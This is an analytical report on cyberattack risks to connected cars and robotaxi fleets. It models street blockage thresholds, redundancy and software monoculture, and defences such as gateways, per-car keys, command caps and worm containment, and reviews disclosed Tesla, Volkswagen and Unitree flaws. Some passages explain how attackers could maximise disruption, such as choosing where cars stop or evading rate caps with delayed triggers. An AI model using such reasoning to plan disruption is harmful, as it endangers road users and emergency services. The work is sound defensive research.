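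The threshold is a density, so the share of cars an attacker must stop depends on how full the streets are. That share is about 20% at rush hour, according to Georgia Tech, and about 30% at midday, according to Thomas. If 40% of the cars on the road were connected, an attacker would have to stop half of those at rush hour. Silverberg, one of the physicists, conceded to Thomas that 30% was "a tall order". It is less far-fetched, though, when a few manufacturers make many of a city's cars.

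Serious problems would begin well before enough cars had stopped to fragment the city. According to Georgia Tech, stopping 10% of cars at rush hour would make traffic across Manhattan so slow and dense that ambulances and fire engines could not get through quickly.

### What dividing a fleet gains

Vivek advised splitting up the digital network so that nobody can reach too many cars through one part of it. This limits the damage from one break-in. But 20 networks give attackers 20 targets, and if each is as easy to break into as the single network was, there will be 20 times as many break-ins. Whether the split is still worthwhile depends on which effect is larger.

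Suppose a fleet is divided into k equal networks, each as likely to be broken into as the undivided fleet was. Each break-in then disables 1/k of the cars, and so about 1/k² of the pairs that could block a two-lane road. As long as the chance of a blockage is small, it is nearly proportional to the number of these pairs, so it also falls to about 1/k² of its former value. Break-ins are k times as frequent, so overall the road should close about 1/k as often, or about a quarter as often with four networks.

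The condition about small chances is important. The table applies the formula to the same 1 km road and shows how many times the road would close if attackers broke into each network 100 times, always on separate occasions.

| Cars the whole fleet would leave disabled, per km per lane | One network | Four networks | Twenty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 25 | 5 |
| 13 | 99 | 104 | 24 |

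In the top row the 1/k rule works well. In the bottom row, dividing the fleet into four doesn't make this road close less often, because each break-in is much less likely to close it but there are four times as many break-ins. A fleet that dense has to be divided into many more parts before the road closes less often. Dividing it into four still helps the city as a whole, because a quarter of 13 cars per kilometre per lane is far below the density at which Manhattan fragments.

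If every car in the city were connected, dividing them equally among four networks would not be enough protection. A break-in to one network at rush hour would stop 25% of the traffic, more than the 20% that fragments Manhattan. With 20 equal networks, it would stop 5%, half the share that delays ambulances across the city.

Dividing a fleet into 20 separate networks doesn't reduce the expected number of closures on one-lane streets. Each break-in stops a twentieth as many cars and closes about a twentieth as many streets, but there are 20 times as many break-ins. The closures do come in smaller batches, which helps a city with a limited number of tow trucks. Division reduces closures most on wide avenues.

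These figures assume that the networks fail separately. If all 20 have the same flaw and an attacker uses it on all of them together, the "one network" column applies instead. In the top row with 20 networks, if one break-in in ten comes from a flaw that opens all of them at once, the expected number of closures rises from 0.6 to about 1.6, and the shared flaw accounts for two-thirds of them. Separate companies can easily end up with the same weakness, as two carmakers did when they left their login servers on the same factory-set password.

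Georgia Tech reports that Vivek also suggested making sure that cars next to each other can't be hacked at the same time. Blocking a two-lane road takes two stopped cars side by side, so in principle this would prevent nearly all such blockages. It would be hard to arrange, because cars change neighbours every few seconds.

### How realistic the threshold is

Vivek and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound, so fewer cars might be enough. They left out several things that could make a city easier to block: intersections, where one stopped car can obstruct two streets; queues that spill into neighbouring streets; panic; and passengers who get out and walk among the cars. Yunker, who co-led the study, expects that cities without Manhattan's grid, such as Atlanta, Boston or Los Angeles, would do worse because they have fewer alternative routes.

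The largest simplification is probably that the cars stop at random places. An attacker who chose the places would need far fewer cars. Two cars stopped side by side close a two-lane road, whereas random stopping takes about 26 cars per kilometre to be 99% sure of closing it. With ordinary connected cars, the attacker would have to wait until the right cars happened to be at the chosen place. An intruder in a robotaxi operator's back end might be able to send the cars there first.

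Other simplifications make the threshold too low. In the model, nobody tows a stopped car or pushes it to the kerb, and no car rolls to the side of the road before it stops. These assumptions are reasonable for the first few minutes, the period the study was meant to describe, but much less so after an hour, at least if tow trucks can get through.

The disabled cars also stop without hitting anything. Later simulations cover attacks that leave the cars moving. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) models six attacks on adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In one of them, the car responds to a vehicle farther ahead instead of the one directly in front, which could cause a rear-end collision. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous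 Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates false messages sent to a single car or to a group driving in formation. An attack that caused crashes would injure people, and it would probably need fewer cars to close a road, because wreckage can spread over several lanes.

### Jams that spread

The 2019 model represents a single moment, with each street either open or closed. Some of the same physicists later simulated how traffic changes over time. In *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues modelled grids of one-lane roads and found that jams spread from closed roads to their neighbours. Given enough time, even a small share of hacked cars caused significant gridlock.

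*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) models how road closures spread through a five-by-five grid of intersections. The grid has 80 one-lane roads, counting each direction separately, and each is 200 metres long with room for 25 cars. An average trip uses 5 roads, so closing one at random immediately blocks about 6% of trips. Cars on those trips queue behind the closure until their road is full, which closes that road too and blocks more trips.

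He describes the growth with an equation. Let J be the number of cars stuck in the jam, r the rate at which new cars set out, B the share of trips that the jam blocks, and K the number of cars the streets can hold:

Growth of J = r × B × (1 − (J/K)²)

New cars join the jam at the rate r × B. B rises as the jam gets longer, so the jam grows faster. The last factor slows the growth when the streets are nearly full. In the simulations, the jam grows until stopped cars fill the whole grid.

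Vivek took the start and end points of morning rush-hour trips in Boston from mobile-phone records and assumed that everyone takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Almost 80% of the routes passed through the most important 5% of intersections, and 10% passed through a single intersection. If an attack closed the most important intersections, stopped cars would fill half of the city in two to four hours. Closing more than the most important 5% hardly sped this up.

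These results are probably too pessimistic. Lorries break down on city streets every day without filling them with stopped cars, because other drivers go around and somebody removes the lorry. Vivek's equation includes neither response, so every car whose planned route crosses the jam drives into it and stays there. By contrast, the Manhattan model counts the city as connected if any open path exists, however long, as though every driver could find it. Real drivers with navigation apps are somewhere in between, so the number of stopped cars needed to paralyse a city for an afternoon is probably below the Manhattan threshold but well above the number needed to close one road, which is enough in the small grid.

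### Harm below the threshold

No robotaxi fleet is close to the city-wide threshold. At 13 cars per kilometre per lane, the 100 or so cars that stopped in Wuhan would cover less than 4 km of two-lane road. According to Jacobs, Waymo had more than 800 cars in the whole San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025, enough to cover about 31 km of two-lane road.

Far fewer cars can disrupt traffic locally. During San Francisco's power cut that month, six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf, seven more closed a road at Alamo Square, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

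## Backup systems and differing designs

Six stopped robotaxis were enough to block an intersection in San Francisco, so it matters how often a single car fails and what it does afterward. Engineers usually deal with failures through redundancy, which works very well against a burnt-out chip but can be useless against a bug that is also in the backup.

### Backups inside one car

If a robotaxi's main computer freezes at 35 mph, there is no driver to take over, so another computer has to act within moments. Waymo says its cars always have a secondary computer running in the background, designed to bring the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary one has failed.

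The second computer can only do this if the brakes and steering still work, so Waymo's cars have backups for those too. It also needs electricity, and according to an article reposted on dotat.at, Waymo says that these systems have separate power sources, so a power failure at the main computer won't disable the second one. The sensors have overlapping fields of view, which helps if one fails.

Fox News reports that in Waymo's newest design, two computers can run the full workload in parallel, and either can take over from the other. This is better for the traffic behind the car, because a backup that can still drive may get the car to the kerb, while one that can only stop prevents a crash but may leave the car in the lane.

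Waymo (2017) claimed that its cars had backups for steering, braking, power and computing, and ran thousands of self-checks per second. This is the company's own account of what its engineers meant to build, and outsiders can't work out from it how often the backups fail when a car needs them.

A frozen computer is fairly easy to detect because it stops responding, but it is much harder to detect one that runs normally and mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. To catch that kind of error, a car needs a simpler system that makes its own judgement and can veto the main software. Waymo claims to have one. The dotat.at article describes "independent collision avoidance systems" that scan the road ahead and can brake for an obstacle the main computer missed. The rule-based program that Eslami and Yu propose would do a similar job.

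A checker can be simple because it only has to decide whether something solid is in the way, while the driving software has to find a good path through traffic. A smaller program usually has fewer bugs, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

But every system that can stop the car can also stop it for no reason. If two systems each brake needlessly on a fraction q of trips, the car brakes needlessly on about 2q of them. And since every car in the fleet has the same checker, a bad update to the checker could stop them all.

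Conventional cars also have some redundancy that nobody planned as a safety feature. Their many control units often process the same sensor data separately, as Sghaier and colleagues point out. Newer designs, which use a few powerful computers, remove this duplication as waste, so engineers who want backups have to add them deliberately.

### How much a second part helps

If a part has probability q of failing on a given day, two such parts that fail independently will both fail that day with probability q². For q = 0.001, that is one day in a million on average.

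This assumes that the car can identify which part has failed. If two computers are running and give different answers, the car can detect that one is wrong but not which one. It can stop, which is often acceptable for a car, or it can be built with a third computer and follow the majority.

A two-of-three vote fails when at least two of the computers fail. There are three possible pairs. Each pair fails while the third computer works with probability q²(1 − q), and all three fail with probability q³, so the total is

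P = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For small q, this is about 3q², or three in a million in the example. That is three times the figure for two computers, but voting doesn't require knowing beforehand which computer is wrong.

Real parts share some causes of failure. The beta-factor model, which engineers use to allow for this, assumes that a share b of each part's failures comes from causes that disable both parts together. The rest are independent. Then

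Joint failure = bq + [(1 − b)q]²

If each of two systems fails with probability q = 0.001, and a fraction b = 0.05 of those failures have a shared cause that disables both, then shared causes disable the pair 50 times in a million and independent failures coincide 0.9 times in a million. Although 95% of each system's failures are independent, the pair fails about 51 times in a million, compared with once if all failures were independent.

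A third computer hardly helps here. If any one of three computers could keep the car safe, the second term would become a cube and nearly vanish, but the first would still be 50 in a million. Halving b would cut the total almost in half. An engineer with money for only one improvement should therefore probably make the two existing computers less alike, or move one of them away from the coolant pipe that runs above both.

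### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is meant to keep redundant programs from all failing in the same way. N teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a vote decides between their outputs. The method's inventors expected the teams to make different mistakes, which the vote would cancel out.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment described in their 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They wrote that the idea was already in use. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed.

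For the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were not allowed to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

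Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from the two universities often failed together, so a shared teacher can't explain the result. More than one student forgot, for example, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changes the answer.

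Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same places. Suppose, for example, that 1% of driving situations are hard, and that each of two programs fails in 10% of the hard situations and in none of the easy ones. Each program then fails in 0.1% of all situations, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together in one situation in a million. But if their failures are independent only within the hard situations, both fail in 10% × 10% = 1% of those, or 100 situations in a million overall.

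In this example the programs don't influence each other at all. Once the situation is fixed, they fail independently, and the excess comes entirely from the uneven difficulty. In general, if q is the average failure rate across situations,

Joint failure = q² + the variance of the failure rate across situations

The variance is zero only if every situation is equally hard, and driving situations certainly differ in difficulty. For example, two perception programs from rival companies will probably both struggle with an unlit cyclist in heavy rain.

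### The dispute and the later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who had helped invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers", that 200 test cases were too few, and that a six-page specification was too small a task. They argued that a disciplined method would have removed most of the mistakes before the vote. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

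In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 test cases were only an entry requirement for the experiment. Their most important point is that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. Two programs with different bugs can still give wrong answers on the same input, and a vote then fails just as it would if the bugs were identical. A separate NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, also rejected independence, and one of the UCLA critics had worked on it.

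Knight and Leveson were therefore right about independence, but their reply also contains a fairly encouraging result for N-version programming. A single program failed on about 0.0007 of the inputs and a majority vote of three on 0.00004, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. Based on the published failure counts, a vote of three independent programs would have failed on only around 0.000001. The beta-factor model reproduces the measured rate if b is a little over 5%, close to the share in the example above.

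The long argument was still going in 2005, when Cai, Lyu and Vouk called the subject "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu was one of the original critics.

AI has recently made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding systems built on 23 models write programs for the original missile task in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

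Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program had 10,469 failures. The other 47 average about 173, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program. About a third of the groups still failed, typically on a little over 400 inputs, as happens when two of the three programs share a mistake and outvote the correct one.

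Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on 224 short programming problems. Voting among three versions of a program achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. Switching to another model helped much more than switching to another programming language. A carmaker that uses an AI model to write its software should therefore use a different model for the backup version, rather than the same model in another programming language.

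All these tasks are tiny compared with driving, and each has a single correct answer. Two good driving programs may choose different safe paths around a parked van, so a simple vote between them wouldn't work. This is another reason to use a checker, which only has to reject dangerous paths.

### A fleet has fewer designs than cars

A fleet of 2,500 cars that all run the same two driving programs has only two programs in total. How well the backups work in one car therefore doesn't show how well they protect the whole fleet.

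Suppose each of the 2,500 cars has two computers, with the same q = 0.001 per day and b = 0.05. If the shared cause is a leaking pipe above both computers, it affects one car at a time. About once every eight days, some car loses both computers and can be towed. If the shared cause is a bug that appears in every car at the same moment, such as a mishandled date, the whole fleet stops about once in 55 years.

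The recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars in June 2026 was for this second kind of problem. If software handles a ramp closure wrongly, a spare computer running the same software will make the same mistake. A different program in the backup could help, at least by bringing the cars to the kerb, but only if something detects that the main program is wrong.

### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists have argued since 2003 about whether it is dangerous for so many computers to run the same software. They call this a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, said that Microsoft's dominance put computing at risk for this reason. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, quoted their demand that "the goal must be to break the monoculture". *Diversity Not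 the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported Geer's point that no number of backup copies will protect a system if all its components are the same, which also applies to cars.

The first objection to using different systems was that it added work. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) doubted that an IT department could secure eight kinds of web server better than one, since security staff are scarce.

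Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 report's seven authors, later came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know them less well. He added that two designs are little better than one, noting that South America's potatoes owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties. A second design can even make a network less secure by giving an intruder another way in. He also wrote that the original argument had exaggerated how alike computers are. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because their networks, settings and antivirus programs differed. This last point applies less to a robotaxi fleet, whose operator tries to keep all the cars on the same version with the same settings.

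The most useful work for cars comes from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University (Schneider and Schneier are different people), who held a workshop on the risks when the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit, and a monoculture affects each kind differently.

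Configuration attacks exploit setup mistakes, such as the default password that two carmakers left on their login servers. A monoculture helps against these attacks because experts can get one configuration right and copy it everywhere.

Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, as the Jeep hack did. These attacks worried Geer, and a monoculture does make them worse. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend automated diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program without affecting what it computes, for example by storing data at different memory addresses. An attack written for one copy will then usually fail on the others. This doesn't require paying for a second development team, and they conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defence.

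According to the workshop report, a program protected by automated diversity tends to crash when an attack is blocked. On an office computer, a crash is much better than a theft, but in a robotaxi it stops the car, which is enough for an attacker who wants to block streets. Automated diversity also does not help against errors of judgement. Every scrambled copy still computes the same thing, so every car will make the same mistake, such as driving into a construction site.

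Trust attacks exploit the trust between machines. A mix of designs can make them easier, since an intruder can pick the weakest machine and use it to reach the rest. The Subaru break-in was a trust attack, since the cars would still have carried out commands from their usual server if half of them had run different software.

Two designs may also be less different than they look. Birman and Schneider note that a shared standard is a kind of monoculture. Shared code is another kind. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) describes how self-driving software draws on open-source libraries, purchased modules and outside mapping services. Two competing fleets may therefore share a flawed library.

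### When a second design pays off for cars

Schneier's doubts about having just two designs can be tested with the blockage formula from the Manhattan study. Suppose two equally common designs replace a single design, and each is as easy to break into as the old one. The table shows how often a 1 km two-lane road would close if attackers broke into each design 100 times, on separate occasions.

| Cars the whole fleet would leave disabled, per km per lane | One design | Two designs |
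|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 45 |
| 13 | 99 | 140 |

A second design makes things worse on this road if the fleet is dense, as Schneier would expect, but cuts closures nearly in half if the fleet is sparse. Today's robotaxi fleets are sparser than any in the table, so for now the results support Geer's view.

They favour him only if the second design is about as secure as the first. In the top row, the benefit disappears if each of the two designs is about 1.9 times as easy to break into as the single design. A company that splits its security team between two complete driving systems might well weaken each of them that much. A city served by two companies, each with its own engineers, is better off, and neither company has to pay for two systems.

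Within one company, a full second driving system is hard to justify. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford one, and thought engineers would more likely duplicate only the functions whose failure does the most damage. In a robotaxi, those are stopping safely and refusing a dangerous manoeuvre. Both are small enough for a separate team to write and test, using different libraries and, where possible, different sensors. The cost is modest, and the second program can be useful without being perfect, since voting cut failures by a factor of about 17 even among programs that shared some mistakes. It would do little, though, against an intruder who could replace both it and the main software with one stolen signing key.

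## Barriers that keep a break-in small

Backups do little against a stolen signing key, so operators also need barriers that limit how far one break-in can reach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, recommends several in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). The document assumes that attackers will sometimes get into part of a car, and advises that the rest of the car should stay safe when they do. This advice isn't binding on carmakers.

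### A gateway inside the car

Unlike the brakes, the computer behind the dashboard screen needs a connection to the outside world. A gateway is a small computer between the two that should pass only the kinds of message on a fixed list. For example, it might let the car's speed through to the navigation display but block commands from the display to the brakes. It is meant to close paths like the one from the Jeep's radio to its brakes.

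In 2021 Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and a colleague showed how a drone could take over the entertainment system of a parked Tesla over Wi-Fi from up to 100 metres away. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could open the doors and change the steering and acceleration modes but couldn't drive the car. The barrier therefore protected the most important function. The mode changes presumably got through because drivers choose the modes on the same screen, and a gateway can't distinguish a driver's command from an intruder's.

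The gateway also has to accept updates, which gives attackers a way into it. An intruder who already controlled a Model 3's entertainment system could take over its gateway through a mistake in the update process, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023).

A gateway also does not help if a part with a radio link sits on the protected side. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a module that received signals from the tyre-pressure sensors. Until Tesla fixed the flaw, a nearby attacker could take over the module and send any message to the CAN bus.

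Separating a car's systems requires more wiring and is less convenient. NHTSA suggests giving critical sensors their own wires so that nobody can fake their signals on a shared bus, but carmakers are trying to get rid of wires. Independent garages also need access to the car's computers. NHTSA admits that this access is hard to balance with security, and says that neither aim excuses neglecting the other.

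### A different key for each car

A gateway protects the driving controls of one car, but an attack that gets past it will work on every car of the same design. Giving each car its own keys makes the attacker start again with each car. NHTSA recommends that no credential taken from one car should give access to another.

The KARR anti-theft devices broke this rule, and the Volkswagen Group had broken it on a much larger scale. Garcia, Oswald and colleagues found in *Lock It and Still Lose It* (2016) that remote locking in most of the group's cars since 1995 relied on the same few master keys worldwide. The group sold almost 100 million cars from 2002 to 2015, and the researchers thought the vast majority were vulnerable. A thief still had to be near enough to record a signal from the owner's remote control. According to Digital Trends, the researchers said the newer Golf 7 was immune because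 it used unique keys.

Tesla has applied the idea to commands that arrive over the internet. Each car stores a list of the apps its owner has approved and carries out a command only if one of those apps has signed it with its secret key. Tesla's *Developer's Guide to Virtual Keys* says that even Tesla's own servers can't bypass this check. If so, someone who broke into those servers could not use these commands the way the researchers used Subaru's.

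This protection has gaps, though. It is weaker for the cars most likely to belong to a fleet, because Tesla can add keys remotely to cars sold through its programme for businesses. According to Tesla's *vehicle command*, Model S and Model X cars from before 2021 don't support the new check. An app also keeps its secret key on its own server, so if 10,000 owners have approved the app, an intruder on that server may be able to command all their cars.

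The servers also have to check which car a key belongs to. GitLab's *Tesla Fleet Telemetry allows spoofing telemetry for arbitrary vehicles* describes a flaw that let someone with one car's stolen certificate pose as any other car. The attacker could send false reports to the server, but could not send commands to the cars.

Unique keys mostly add administrative work. Someone has to create, store and replace a key for every car, and the place that stores all the keys needs better protection than any one car.

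### Separate back ends

An operator can give each city, region or brand its own servers, passwords and administrators. The Subaru login would have reached cars in one country instead of three if each country had a separate back end. Dividing a fleet can greatly reduce road closures, as the figures for 20 networks showed, if the networks don't fail together.

But with ten back ends, the staff have to repair each one separately and could leave a default password in place on any of them. The operator also loses some redundancy. If the servers in Phoenix fail, those in San Francisco can take over only if they have access to Phoenix's cars, and an intruder in the San Francisco servers would then have that access too. A sensible compromise might be to keep this access switched off until a region needs help.

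Dividing a company into brands does not by itself separate their back ends. Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda were separate brands but shared master keys. Outside suppliers can also link systems that the carmaker has kept separate. Tessie's *Vehicle Command Behavior* advertises a service for app developers that automatically chooses the right Tesla region and signs the commands. This is convenient, but it means one company can have access to cars in several regions.

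### Commands a moving car refuses

Some commands that are useful in a workshop are dangerous on a motorway. NHTSA gives the example of a test that switches off one of a car's brakes. The car could run the test only at low speed, never switch off all the brakes together, and end the test after a short time. The devices the Austin dealership used to immobilise late payers' cars had a similar limit, so the former employee's attack stranded customers but didn't cut anyone's engine while they were driving.

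However, the car must correctly detect that it is moving, and NHTSA warns that a faked speed message could make its control units treat it as stationary. A speed reading sent over a dedicated wire from the sensor to the brake controller would be harder to fake.

This barrier does less for robotaxis than for family cars, because a robotaxi's operator sometimes needs to stop or redirect it from the back end while it is on the road. Engineers can still limit how the car responds. A remote "stop" command could always make the car pull over at the next safe place, so that even an attacker's command would leave the lane clear. But then the operator's own staff couldn't stop a car instantly either, even if it were heading for a flooded underpass.

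### A cap on each account

Operators can also limit how many cars one staff account may command in an hour. Suppose the limit is 20, and an intruder uses a stolen account for three hours before anyone notices. The intruder reaches 60 cars, or 2.4% of a fleet of 2,500, and would need more than five days to reach them all. In general,

Cars reached = stolen accounts × hourly cap × hours until someone notices

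The number of cars reached is proportional to each factor. Twenty stolen accounts would reach 1,200 cars in the same three hours, while an alarm after 15 minutes would limit one account to five cars. The cap can also help raise the alarm, because an employee who normally deals with six cars an hour and suddenly reaches 20 should get a phone call.

Even 60 well-placed cars might block ten intersections, since six stopped cars blocked one in San Francisco. An intruder could also stay below the cap for weeks while leaving a delayed instruction in each car, then trigger them all at once. A cap on commands therefore needs a rule that instructions expire quickly.

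A single car can't enforce the cap because it doesn't receive the commands sent to other cars. A server has to do the counting, preferably one that the capped accounts can't change. The cap also can't apply to the dispatch program, which must send trips to thousands of cars, so it won't stop an intruder who controls that program.

A low cap also slows legitimate work. After an earthquake, one account limited to 20 cars an hour would need 40 hours to pull 800 cars off the road. The operator needs an exception for emergencies, and requiring several people to approve it would make it harder to abuse.

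Users may go around a limit that annoys them. Ekinci (2025) wanted to adjust his Tesla's charging every ten seconds, which takes up to 8,640 commands a day, but Tesla had introduced a limit of about 50 requests. He switched to a local Bluetooth connection, which had no limit. This is harmless for one car at home, but if a fleet's operations staff found a similar way around a limit, an intruder could use it too.

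### When machines infect one another

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Once it has started, it doesn't need the back end, so separate servers and capped accounts do little to stop it. Whether it spreads depends on R, the average number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* takes this measure from the study of diseases.

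Suppose R is 0.8. The first machine infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. The average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is 5 machines for R = 0.8. At R = 0.5 it is 2, and at R = 0.95 it is 20. Individual outbreaks vary a good deal around these averages. If the number of machines that each one infects follows the usual random pattern (a Poisson distribution), about 45% of outbreaks at R = 0.8 never get past the first machine, while a few reach dozens.

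Above 1 the sum grows without limit, and only the size of the fleet stops it. Write z for the share of the fleet that a large outbreak eventually infects. A machine escapes only if none of the infected machines passes the worm to it, which has a probability of about e^(−Rz), so

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The equation gives 58% of the fleet for R = 1.5 and 80% for R = 2. Some outbreaks still die out early by chance, about 42% at R = 1.5. The equation assumes that every machine is equally likely to meet every other.

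It helps to split R into the things that an operator can change:

R = m × v × p × d

Here m is the number of new machines an infected machine contacts per day, v is the share of them with the vulnerable software, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the number of days before somebody cleans or isolates the infected machine. With 10 contacts a day, identical software, a success rate of one in four and two days before cleaning or isolation, R is 5, and nearly the whole fleet becomes infected.

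If half of the machines run different software that the worm can't attack, R drops to 2.5, and the worm still infects about 89% of the vulnerable half, or 45% of the fleet. If the operator also isolates infected machines within half a day, R falls to about 0.63 and the average outbreak infects fewer than three machines. Half-day isolation would not be enough on its own, because R is still 1.25 if all the machines run the same software. Unique keys may lower p to nearly zero if a key from one machine is useless on the next.

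An operator can therefore stop a worm without repairing every machine. With R = 5, repairing just over 80% of them brings R below 1. NHTSA also recommends that makers be able to change network rules quickly for one car, some cars or all of them, which would shorten d. But anyone who gained control of that ability could cut off the whole fleet.

For a worm that spreads by short-range radio, how closely the machines are packed matters too. A machine with a radio range of a kilometres, moving at u kilometres per hour, sweeps a strip 2a wide. If there are ρ vulnerable machines per square kilometre, it passes 2auρ of them each hour. It infects a share p, and keeps doing so for T hours, so R = 2auρpT. Setting R equal to 1 gives the critical density:

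ρ = 1/(2aupT)

*The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices* (2008) found that no epidemic is possible when the density of devices is below a critical threshold. If, to take invented numbers, cars had a radio range of 10 metres, drove at 20 km/h, passed on the worm in 5% of encounters and were cleaned 10 hours after infection, the critical density would be 5 cars per square kilometre. Halving the radio range would double it.

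Self-driving cars park side by side at depots rather than moving freely across an open plane, and an infected car has all night to infect its neighbours. But it soon runs out of new neighbours, and *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) found that this kind of clustering makes it harder for a worm to spread than simpler models predict. A worm might infect every car at one depot without reaching the rest of the fleet, at least until the cars leave in the morning.

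### The Unitree robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. The robots all trusted the same built-in keys, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of one. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported the researchers' warning that the flaw was "wormable", meaning an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help.

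The flaw affected such different machines because all Unitree models use firmware from the same original code, according to GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025). In a room full of Unitree robots, v would have been close to 1, and the shared keys would have kept p high. But GCVE records only a proof of concept, and the researchers' published demonstration just restarted a robot.

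R also depends on where the robots are. A single robot in a university lobby has no other robots to infect, whereas one in a warehouse may have dozens nearby. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot-security company, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. This is effective, but owners lose a convenient way to set up their robots. Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July and said in late September that it had completed most of the fixes.

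In a second case, in 2026, Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud service would unlock the secret key of a G1 humanoid for any logged-in user, without checking who owned the robot. Combined with other flaws in the robot itself, this allowed one G1 to attack another. Paganini (2026) notes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in the same room, so nobody knows what R would be in a real building.

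Unitree has since added the ownership check to its cloud. The flaws in the robots are slower to fix, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release had fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

### Has anyone shown a car-to-car worm?

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a worm that spreads from car to car. Weinmann said that his 2021 attack on Teslas could have spread this way if combined with one more flaw, but that he and his colleague had chosen not to build a worm. Other carmakers used the faulty component too, according to Security Affairs' *Hacking a Tesla Model X with a DJI Mavic 2 drone*, so a mix of brands would not necessarily have stopped it.

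The closest example so far came in August 2026, when Tobias Scharnowski and Kristian Covic presented a worm that moved between car equipment from four companies. It started with a cable plugged into a Tesla home charger, then spread without further human help, by Wi-Fi to an Alpine entertainment unit and by Bluetooth to chargers from two other makers. They ran it on hardware from a hacking contest. According to iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026), Scharnowski said they had not shown it spreading across arbitrary vehicles or chargers.

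Many cars in a fleet use the same chargers, so a charger might pass a worm between two cars that never come near each other. The worm may not need a radio connection to spread this way. The security company Synacktiv found that Teslas appear able to update Tesla's home charger through the charging cable, a feature Tesla hasn't publicly documented.

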